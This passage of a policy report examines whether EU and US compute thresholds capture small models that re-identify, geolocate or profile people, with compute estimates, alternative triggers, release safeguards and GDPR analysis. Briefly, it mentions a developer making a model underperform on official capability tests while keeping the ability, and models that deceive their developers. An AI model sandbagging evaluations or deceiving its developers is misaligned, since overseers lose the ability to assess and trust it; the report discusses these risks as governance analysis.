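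The US federal government had its own threshold from 2023 to 2025. President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to propose a federal law that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the two state thresholds stand unless a court or Congress sets them aside.

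### Where the tested models fall

The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, which also appears in the Commission's guidelines, gives a rough estimate of a model's training compute (C) from its number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), if the developer has published both.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Result in earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 51% of first guesses about Reddit users correct |
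| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 57% of guesses on synthetic comments correct |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Right city and country for 87% of travel photos |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which 17 billion per token | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Named 43% of the interviewees that any model could name |

Llama 4 Maverick is not a small model, but it falls below the systemic-risk threshold because the formula counts only the 17 billion parameters it uses for each token. Llama 2 7B also falls below the lower threshold for general-purpose models.

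A model with 30 billion parameters would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 56 trillion tokens. The most heavily trained models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion, so a future model near the upper limit for small models could cross that threshold. A 30-billion-parameter model would need about 560 trillion tokens to reach the American thresholds.

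The Commission's examples also show that a model's size is only a loose guide to its training compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, while one with 600 million parameters took more because its developer used far more text.

The estimation method can also change which side of the threshold a model falls on. The Commission estimates that one unnamed model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train, based on 370,000 hours of chip use. The details match Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. If it is the same model, the token formula gives about 6.6 × 10²², which is below the threshold. Developers may use either method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

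Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, makes training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. The guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so a small model could learn from one far above the threshold and still stay below it.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Many people modify open-weight models and publish the results, but the Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

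If the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, a third of the relevant threshold applies instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary model only has to document the modification and the data used for it, while one who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

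The Commission uses a proportion because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. It offers no data for choosing a third and accepts that few modifications may currently reach that level. In its *General FAQ*, it presents this as a benefit, since most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning rarely comes close to a third. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was about 14%.

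California's law also excludes most people who modify existing models. It counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total but covers only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute. Someone who downloads a frontier model and trains it to find people would not be covered.

### GeoVista-7B as a worked example

Wang and colleagues built GeoVista-7B, their geolocation model, from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which has about 8 billion parameters if one includes the part that reads images. Alibaba reports up to 18 trillion training tokens for the underlying language model and another 4.1 trillion for the version that handles images. The base model's training compute was therefore about

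6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (22.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is rough, but it would have to be about ten times too high for the model to fall below 10²³, or nearly ten times too low for the model to reach 10²⁵. A modifier would have to exceed a third of the estimate, which is 3.5 × 10²³.

Wang and colleagues first trained the model once on about 2,000 worked examples of at most 32,768 tokens each. That is at most 6.6 × 10⁷ tokens, so this stage took no more than

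6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (6.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 pictures. Suppose that the model made eight attempts at each picture, that every attempt ran to the full length, and that training went through the pictures once. That would be about 3.1 × 10⁹ tokens. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six, so the total is

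8 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The whole modification therefore used about 0.02% of the compute that went into the base model. The Commission's test requires a third, roughly 1,700 times more. To reach that, the developers would have had to use around 21 million pictures instead of 12,000. An A100 chip running at full speed could do the calculations for the actual modification in about a week. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10²⁵ operations, those calculations would cost about $140, although real training runs are less efficient and the web searches cost extra.

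| Duty | Alibaba, for the base model | GeoVista's developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU: technical documentation, information for other companies, EU representative | Probably exempt because of the open licence | No |
| EU: copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes, by August 2027 | No |
| EU: testing, systemic-risk assessment, incident reports, security | No | No |
| California and New York: safety frameworks, model and incident reports | No | No |

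Alibaba has until August 2027 to comply because it released the base model before the EU's duties began in August 2025. Neither of its two remaining duties concerns geolocation.

The Commission could still argue that GeoVista's developers made a significant change, since the one-third test is only indicative. Training more than doubled the model's city accuracy on GeoBench, but it is unclear from the guidelines whether a large gain on one task counts. Even if it did, the developers would only have to document their changes and the data they used.

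A vendor could move further outside these rules by making a model more specialised. Under the guidelines, for example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, because it performs only a narrow set of tasks. By the same reasoning, a model that could only work out where photographs were taken would fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, however accurate it was. The AI Act's separate rules on prohibited and high-risk uses could still apply to a product built on it.

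The Commission's power to designate models is unlikely to help either. The Commission would have to find that GeoVista's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include how many users a model has, but people can run downloaded weights without registering.

### Would a model above the threshold have to be tested?

The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include some privacy harms. *Recital 110*, as reproduced by the European Commission, mentions "harming privacy with threats to democratic values and human rights", which could describe a model that helps a government unmask its critics. The recital does not name re-identification or profiling.

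The European Commission (2025) published the more detailed list in a code of practice that gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter describe the code as voluntary and the chapter as meant for the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3.

The safety chapter names four systemic risks:

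- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs

As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, developers who sign the code must also look for other risks before major decisions such as releasing a new model. The code's examples include risks to "privacy and the protection of personal data". A developer must therefore consider privacy when listing risks, but does not have to conclude that re-identification is a systemic risk.

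To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. If an 8-billion-parameter model can guess where a writer lives, the developer of a much larger model can argue that this risk does not meet the first condition and that nobody has to test for it. That argument becomes easier to make as more models gain the ability.

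Some kinds of re-identification could still qualify. In the Hacker News test by Lermen and colleagues, near-certain matches depended heavily on the reasoning stage, where a small model would probably struggle most. A developer could reasonably conclude that matching thousands of accounts with near certainty requires an advanced model and threatens fundamental rights, in which case it would have to test for that ability.

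Tests for harmful manipulation might also cover profiling, because the code's definition of manipulation includes personalised targeting. But a test of whether a model can change someone's mind may not measure whether it can work out that person's name, income or address.

A developer can also comply without following the code. In the text of the law that amended the AI Act in July, the Council of the EU (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Developers who use other methods must show the Commission that these are adequate.

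The American laws leave much less room to cover privacy harms. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. If a model identified every anonymous critic of a government, that alone would not meet the definition. New York's law also focuses on mass casualties and very large financial losses.

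If general abilities reach small models within about a year of appearing in the most advanced ones, re-identification tests on the advanced models could give regulators some warning. Without a clear duty to run such tests and share the results, regulators may first learn of an ability from outside researchers or from someone who misuses it.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose a compute threshold as a first filter for large-scale harm, and do not claim that it would identify every harmful model. They compare it to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a fuller assessment. They would mainly use the threshold to trigger duties such as notification and testing, and the test results would then help determine which safeguards a model needs.

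They also say most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends heavily on how an employer uses a model, so they want rules for that use as well as for the model.

The Institute for Law & AI's article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a similar case, but Heim co-wrote it, so it is not an independent endorsement. The article accepts that models trained with little compute can be dangerous, citing MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that found tens of thousands of toxic molecules in under six hours after researchers set it to search for them. But it rejects a much lower threshold for general-purpose models. More than 200 models had already passed 10²³ operations, and the article argues that these smaller models had not yet posed extreme risks that would justify the extra work for developers and regulators.

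This is a good answer to the criticism that a law on mass-casualty weapons fails to stop stalkers. It is less convincing as an account of how the law deals with privacy, because it relies on other rules to cover the models that the filter lets through. Heim and Koessler cite Article 53 of the AI Act, which applies to all general-purpose models, as the EU's means of addressing risks such as copyright and privacy infringement. The article requires documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The summary might help people find out whether a developer used their posts, but it would not limit what a model can infer from a new post.

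The filter can also miss large-scale harm. A state agency that uses a downloaded model to screen a whole country for critics needs a lot of data and processing time, but neither counts as training compute.

Heim and Koessler also respond to Sara Hooker, who in 2024 questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They agree that the proxy is crude but expect it to weaken gradually. They say improvements made after the main training run can help as much as using 5 to 20 times more compute, but they doubt these will let a model catch up with one trained on thousands of times more.

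GeoVista shows the limits of that argument for narrow tasks. It was fine-tuned with about 0.02% of the compute used to train its base model, yet it was better at naming cities in GeoBench than GPT-5, which almost certainly took far more compute to train. A model's general ability may be a poor guide to how well it locates photographs, which is what a regulator concerned about geolocation needs to know. This one narrow result hardly disproves a claim about general ability.

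As the Institute for Law & AI's article acknowledges, people can also improve results by using more compute after training, for example by running a model several times and choosing the best answer. Ji and colleagues' geolocation model gained accuracy this way, and a threshold based on training compute cannot account for such a gain.

The dispute over how well compute tracks capability matters less for privacy, though. Even a perfect measure of general capability would rank these small models far below the best ones, although they can re-identify, locate or profile some of the people in the test cases.

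### The five test cases

| Test case | What the thresholds require of the actor |
|---|---|
| **Stalker** | Nothing, because the duties fall on developers and a stalker only uses a model. |
| **Profiling business** | Nothing for running a model such as Llama 3.1 8B on customer data. Ordinary fine-tuning would not make the business a provider. |
| **Vendor** | Usually nothing, if the vendor adapts an existing small model as GeoVista's developers did. |
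| **Dataset publisher** | Nothing, because the publisher doesn't develop a model. Re-identification tests by frontier developers could help it judge the risk before release, but the law does not clearly require them. |
| **State agency** | Nothing for using a downloaded model. |

Better enforcement would not change these answers. Cloud companies can confirm that a customer has used 10²⁵ operations, but they would struggle to tell a modification the size of GeoVista's from ordinary work, and someone could make it on their own chips.

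The thresholds also barely restrict lawful uses. A journalist checking a photograph or a hospital testing its records can use the same small models as a stalker without notifying anyone.

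## Changing the trigger or adding safeguards at release

Lawmakers who want frontier rules to cover small models could lower the compute threshold, count more of the compute used to make a model, test what models can do, or select developers by size. They could also require safeguards before a developer publishes a model's weights. A trigger based on the developer's size would bring many popular small models under the rules, but it would miss a small company that copied GeoVista's method and fine-tuned someone else's model. A capability test could cover that company, but it would probably also cover almost every capable general model.

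### Lowering the threshold

Puri estimated how much computing power one person would need to run four harmful campaigns using models with up to 30 billion parameters. He based each campaign on real events. The disinformation campaign copied a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. In the phishing campaign, based on a fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million, a model wrote about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees. The third campaign produced 100,000 fake nude images, and the fourth was a phone scam in which a cloned voice had to reply within a second or two. None of the campaigns involved re-identification, geolocation or profiling.

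Puri measured how much computation each piece of text, image and audio took on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. He then varied details such as model size and post length, and widened the resulting ranges by a factor of ten in each direction. For every campaign, a single V100 or a high-end Mac could handle a large part of the range. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more computation than his highest estimate for any campaign.

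He also asked whether a limit on computing power could stop such campaigns without stopping ordinary work. He examined five business and research tasks and concluded that each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. The table compares his estimates for those tasks with two calculations for harmful uses.

| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-seat call centre's calls for 8 hours | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
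| Screening a 1,000-person organisation's email for phishing for 8 hours | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of self-driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| *Writing the posts for the disinformation campaign* | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |
| *Profiling 100,000 accounts with Llama 3.1 8B* | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

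The rows in italics assume two operations per parameter for each token. The disinformation row uses Puri's ranges of 50,000 to 100,000 posts, 50 to 100 tokens per post, and 2 to 30 billion model parameters. The profiling row assumes 3,000 tokens per account.

On these figures, Puri's conclusion is too strong, because the call centre and the email filter need less compute than the disinformation campaign. But the compute needed for harmful and ordinary tasks does overlap. A limit low enough to stop someone from profiling 100,000 accounts would also stop many companies from training a recommendation engine. An A100 chip running at full speed could profile those accounts in a little over four hours and a single account in a fraction of a second, so no workable limit could stop a stalker from profiling one person.

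Puri's estimates are for running models, so they are an argument against rationing chips. A training threshold counts only the operations used to train a model, and lawmakers could lower it without limiting anyone's hardware.

A threshold of 10²³ operations would cover Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and the Qwen model behind GeoVista, but not Llama 2 7B. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed that level by May 2025. A separate Epoch AI list, ending at about the same time, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵. Lowering the EU's systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²³ would therefore have covered about ten times as many models.

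The number has grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. If ten times as many pass 10²³, the total by then would be roughly 1,000 to 3,000, and steady growth towards that range would put today's number between 500 and 900. This estimate is rough, since the ratio could shrink as more developers train larger models. It also excludes fine-tuned versions, which Epoch AI does not count separately. Puri's leaderboard alone had more than 5,000 open models.

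Even this threshold would not cover the roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations used to turn the Qwen model into GeoVista. A threshold low enough to cover them would also apply to anyone who ran one A100 chip at full speed for about a week.

Lawmakers could instead set a low threshold for one kind of model. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that develops language models, notes that President Biden's order did this for biology, with a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences. A similar rule could single out models trained on photographs with known locations, but 10²³ would be far too high. The 4-billion-parameter REVERSE model learned from 4 million such photographs. If each one amounted to 1,000 tokens, that stage of training took

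6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²⁰ FLOP

which is a thousand times less.

Political pressure is mostly in the other direction. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold because tens of models would soon pass it. One option is to tie the threshold to the largest current model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to about 15 models a year. Such a threshold would rise as the largest models grew, leaving small models further below it.

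The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue test in the state's definitions. The law requires it to keep the rules aimed at models "at the frontier", so it is unlikely to propose covering models with 8 billion parameters.

### Counting more of the compute

In a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now also use reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers.

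A rule that simply adds up training operations counts pre-training and reasoning training equally, although an operation used for reasoning training can add much more ability. OpenAI's o1, probably built from GPT-4o, scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would hardly have changed the score. Some of the gain came from o1's longer reasoning before it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

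Compute totals can also leave out the training of the larger model used in distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Developers also train separate models to score answers during reinforcement learning, and existing rules generally ignore the compute used to train them.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, including failed attempts and the training of any larger model the developer distils. It would exclude work done purely for safety, so that developers have no reason to skimp on that work.

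Counting training compute more fully would put some models over the EU's threshold. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick alongside a much larger model, Behemoth, so that Maverick could learn from it. Epoch AI estimates that Behemoth's training took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If Meta had to include those operations in Maverick's total, Maverick would exceed the threshold.

The same method would make GeoVista look smaller. Casper and colleagues would exempt open models that a developer gets free from someone else, partly because their training compute is often impossible to trace. GeoVista's developers would then leave out the Qwen model and count only their own work and the answers they obtained from ByteDance's model. Even if that model used a trillion parameters for every token, writing all 2,000 worked examples would have taken at most

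2 × 10¹² × (6.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Adding this to their own training gives about 3 × 10²⁰, or one thirty-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

A stricter regulator could include the Qwen model's training, but the total would still be only about a ninth of the threshold. Including all the training behind ByteDance's model might push the total over the threshold, but then any student who trained a small model on a few thousand answers from a leading model would count as a frontier developer.

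Counting the compute used to run a model would not help either. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning about a photograph uses about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so it would have to examine about 36 billion photographs to reach 10²⁵. Nobody could check the count on a private laptop, either.

Better counting of training compute might eventually bring small general models from large companies under the rules. Epoch AI says compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. If Alibaba used nine times as much compute for reasoning training as for pre-training its 7-billion-parameter model, the total would pass the EU's threshold. Someone who later fine-tuned that model to identify where photographs were taken would still fall outside the rules.

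### Testing for the ability itself

Regulators could instead test whether a model can do the harmful task. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a capability test designed for the European Commission's research service, though it measures general ability. The test combines a model's scores on several published benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. It weights the scores using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores that best capture how models differ. The regulator then picks a reference model, GPT-4o in the paper's example, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities.

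A model that does badly on one benchmark need not be tested on the others, which saves work. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the tests and the reference model every six months. Their test would miss a model like GeoVista, which is unusually good at one task that none of the benchmarks covers, so a privacy regulator would need its own tests.

A geolocation test could use recent, unpublished photographs from many regions, taken in bedrooms and on country roads as well as on shopping streets. It would measure how many of a model's guesses fall within 1 km and within 25 km of the true location, first without tools, then with web search, then with a map service. The testers should record refusals separately from wrong answers.

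A re-identification test could use volunteers who have agreed to let models try to identify them. Some volunteers should have no matching account in the pool, as in a real search. The main result would be recall at a fixed precision, such as 90%. Testers should also record the cost of each correct identification, because much of the danger comes from low cost.

They would also have to test each open-weight model after some fine-tuning, because fine-tuning more than doubled the accuracy of GeoVista's base model at naming cities. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing harmful fine-tuned versions before release.

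The hardest decision is where to set the threshold above which a model fails for being too good at the task. In Yan and colleagues' profiling results on their synthetic comments, a threshold of 50% would fail seven of the eight models listed earlier, all but the one with 1 billion parameters. A threshold of 65% would fail only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the Chinese surveillance tool's code, would pass. Any threshold low enough to fail the 8-billion-parameter model would also fail the general models that score higher.

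Geolocation has the same problem, because models learn to recognise places from the same ordinary material that helps them write captions and answer travel questions. Most capable general models that read images would probably fail a test strict enough to catch GeoVista. A rule that stopped developers from publishing the weights of models that failed would keep many useful models off people's own computers. Requiring developers only to publish the test results would do much less harm, and a hospital could use those results to judge whether its "anonymised" records were still safe to release.

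Developers might also try to avoid triggering legal duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that if dangerous abilities trigger these duties, companies have a reason not to look for them. Puri warns that a dishonest developer could make a model do badly on the official test while keeping the ability. Independent testing would reduce both problems, but a regulator could not afford to test every fine-tuned model uploaded.

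Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving costly safety tests for models that pass a general capability threshold or whose developers intend them for high-risk uses. The second condition could cover a vendor that openly sells a geolocation model, however small. That condition depends on what the vendor says the model is for, so a vendor could avoid it by describing the product as a photo organiser.

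### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop model-based triggers and regulate the companies instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. They expect that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, and note that a company's spending changes more slowly than its models do. This trigger gives a company no reason to avoid testing, because a bad result would not bring it under the rules.

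A trigger based on a developer's spending could cover popular small models better than a compute threshold. If Google or Meta met the spending test, lawmakers could require privacy testing for every model the company published, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. A company of that size can afford the testing, and regulators can easily locate it. The revenue tests in California and New York don't achieve this because they apply only to developers that have also passed the compute threshold.

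Lawmakers would have to add the privacy duties themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote their proposal to address new dangers from the most advanced systems, such as cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. They explicitly exclude narrow systems such as facial recognition and note that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal.

The spending test would also miss small vendors. The compute used to train GeoVista would have cost less than a millionth of the $1 billion trigger. A trigger low enough to cover such a vendor would also cover hobbyists and university groups.

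Regulators could also look at how many people use a model. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure this for the AI Act, because a flaw in a widely used model affects more people. Download counts would give some idea of an open model's reach. Casper and colleagues report that the larger gpt-oss model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. But download counts miss copies that people share with each other, and a model with few users could still help a stalker.

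### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers can also build safeguards into a model before releasing it. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove these safeguards, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The safeguards can still affect people who use the model without modifying it and companies that offer it as an online service.

Developers could do much more refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests. In the earlier tests, Llama 2 never refused to profile anyone, whereas OpenAI's o4-mini often refused to locate photographs. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* described a similar contrast in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

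Deciding which privacy requests a model should refuse is harder than deciding which weapons requests it should refuse. A request to build a weapon often reveals its purpose, but a stalker and a grandmother sorting her holiday pictures can both ask where a photograph was taken. Puri notes the same difficulty with fraud, where a phone scam script can look much like ordinary telemarketing. Refusing every question about a photograph's location would frustrate journalists and aid workers, but stalkers could easily get around a model that refused only users who admitted to stalking.

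Profiling is even harder to recognise because a user can present it as routine analysis. Ko and colleagues found that a model may name someone during such an analysis without being asked. Developers might have more success teaching models to leave out names and home addresses unless the user has a clear reason to need them.

Companies can also run a separate filter. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. An online service could use a filter like this to block requests for a stranger's address, but someone running a model at home could leave it out.

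### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to keep the relevant knowledge out of the model by filtering its training text. Casper and colleagues describe research in which this greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. One filtering method took less than 1% of the compute used for the training that followed, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best on a whole scientific field. It has done less to stop models from producing toxic language or to remove knowledge of niche topics, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss did not work.

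Knowledge about weapons is mostly in specialist texts that most users never need, but geolocation depends on common facts, such as the languages on shop signs and the side of the road people drive on. GPT-4 needed information about hook turns to place the commuter in Melbourne, and any guide to driving in the city explains them. Removing such facts would make a model worse at translation, travel advice and geography lessons.

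Many of the facts are also harmless until someone combines them. A model that knows about a city's trams, universities and local slang can combine that knowledge to work out where a writer lives, even if no document in its training data showed it how. A filter that checks one document at a time would struggle to find anything to remove. Casper and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know when models might learn dangerous abilities from harmless data.

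Filtering also can't remove information that the user supplies. Casper and colleagues cite a model that was trained without text on dangerous biology but could still answer questions about it when given a passage containing the answer. Users always supply text about the person when profiling, and a search engine can supply the other information needed for re-identification.

Developers could filter pages about private individuals out of the training data. This should reduce the number of people a model can identify without searching the web, and the model would lose little general knowledge. Filtering would help less with small models, which probably store few facts about such people, and an attacker could still find the pages with a search engine.

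Developers could also leave photographs labelled with their locations out of the training data. That might make a general model worse at geolocation, but it would still learn a lot about places from captions and nearby text. A vendor could then fine-tune the model on labelled photographs, since many are public.

### Staged access and hosting platforms

A developer can let a limited group use a model on the developer's own servers before deciding whether to publish the weights. If Graylark had published GeoSpy's weights at the start, it could not have closed public access later and might never have learned that some users wanted help with stalking.

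Hosted access for vetted users works best for models made for a single sensitive task. A geolocation model has far fewer legitimate users than a general chatbot, so its developer could check each applicant and give access to newsrooms, rescue services and child-protection teams. Researchers could do the same with models they build to study the risk. The model would stay useful, but someone would have to run the servers and decide which applicants to trust.

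A developer can also give partial access by keeping some of a model on its own servers while the rest runs on the user's computer, or by locking the model to approved hardware. Casper and colleagues say that the first method slows the model down and may not keep the hidden part secret, and that the second requires specialised equipment. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without seeing its weights, but existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and GeoVista has 7 billion.

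Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the main place left to apply rules is the website that hosts them. Hugging Face can ban models made for stalking, remove pages that break its rules, and ask uploaders to say what they have tested. Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to find all the models that violate their policies because there are so many. Researchers have developed ways to work out from the weights alone which models descend from which, which could help a platform find copies of a model it has removed.

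Removal often comes too late to stop a popular model from spreading. Puri describes DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images from photographs of women. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and several other sites offered copies after its original page closed. A platform would also find it hard to judge a general model with many lawful uses. Platform rules are better suited to a model advertised as a tool for finding where a stranger lives.

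### The five test cases

| Test case | A different trigger | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|
| **Stalker** | Could require large companies to test the small models that a stalker is likely to download. | Refusals and removals by hosting sites might stop someone with little skill. |
| **Profiling business** | Would place no duty on a business that only uses a model. | Would have little effect, since profiling looks like ordinary text analysis and the business has a software team. |
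| **Vendor** | A capability test could cover the product. The other triggers would usually miss a small vendor. | A hosting site could remove the model, but the vendor could sell it from its own website. |
| **Dataset publisher** | Published test results would help it decide what is safe to release. | Would not protect records that are already public. |
| **State agency** | Would place no duty on an agency that uses a downloaded model. | Would have little effect on an agency with its own technical staff. |

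### The case for openness

Stricter rules on publishing weights would also stop some good uses. A hospital that wants to know whether someone could re-identify its patients from their records may not be allowed to send those records to an outside company, but it can run the test on its own computers with an open model. Casper and colleagues add that open models let independent researchers study safety and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. After DeepSeek published R1, for example, outside researchers could examine a model close to the best then available.

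People can also use open models to defend themselves. For example, they could run a model at home, like the one Wen and Li fine-tuned, to mark identifying passages in a draft before posting it, without showing the draft to anyone.

Experts disagree about how far the defensive use of open-weight models makes up for their use in attacks. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because criminals can change their methods in a week, which a hospital cannot do. His objection is even stronger for privacy, because a company can repair its software after an attack, but a person cannot take back years of posts that strangers have already copied.

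Supporters of openness also argue that regulators should judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with other tools. For a stalker with one photograph, a new small model may add very little. Grok, ChatGPT and reverse image search are all easier to use, and the best closed models are usually more accurate. The small model's main added benefit to the stalker is secrecy. A state agency that wants to process millions of posts also avoids usage limits.

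The marginal risk of open models depends partly on how well closed models protect people. An open model that will locate a stranger's house on request adds little risk if every chatbot will do the same, but it becomes more useful to an attacker if the large companies start to refuse such requests and report stalkers.

The result also depends on which earlier tools a new model is compared with. Each developer can say that its model adds little marginal risk because it is only slightly better than the last one, but after ten such releases, anyone with a laptop may be able to do what once took a trained investigator. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the tools that existed on a fixed date. But if that date were before language models became common, nearly every capable model would add substantial risk, and the regulator would again have to decide whether to restrict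 almost all of them.

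## Applying data protection law

A regulator can apply data protection law without deciding which models are too capable to publish. The GDPR governs what people and organisations do with information about someone, so a company that profiles its customers has the same duties whether it uses GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B or a spreadsheet. But the regulator has to show that the information is personal data and that somebody it can enforce the law against is responsible for it.

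### Is it personal data?

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the GDPR, a regulator deciding whether someone is identifiable must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the organisation holding the data or by somebody else. Relevant factors include cost, time and the available technology. If nobody has such means, the data is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

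The Court of Justice of the EU explained the test in *Breyer* (2016), a case about websites that recorded visitors' IP addresses. It held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. The exception for disproportionate effort gives legal effect to practical obscurity, and it narrows as identification takes less time, money and labour.

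Under the exception for prohibited means, a law that bans re-identification becomes a reason to treat the data as anonymous, and anonymous data loses the GDPR's protection. The European Commission's 2025 draft recital, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), gives the example of EU rules that forbid users of shared health data from re-identifying patients. A ban is weaker evidence that people won't re-identify data when one employee can do it on a laptop in a few minutes than it was when the work took a team of specialists.

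The Court returned to the test in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that winds up failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them that Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

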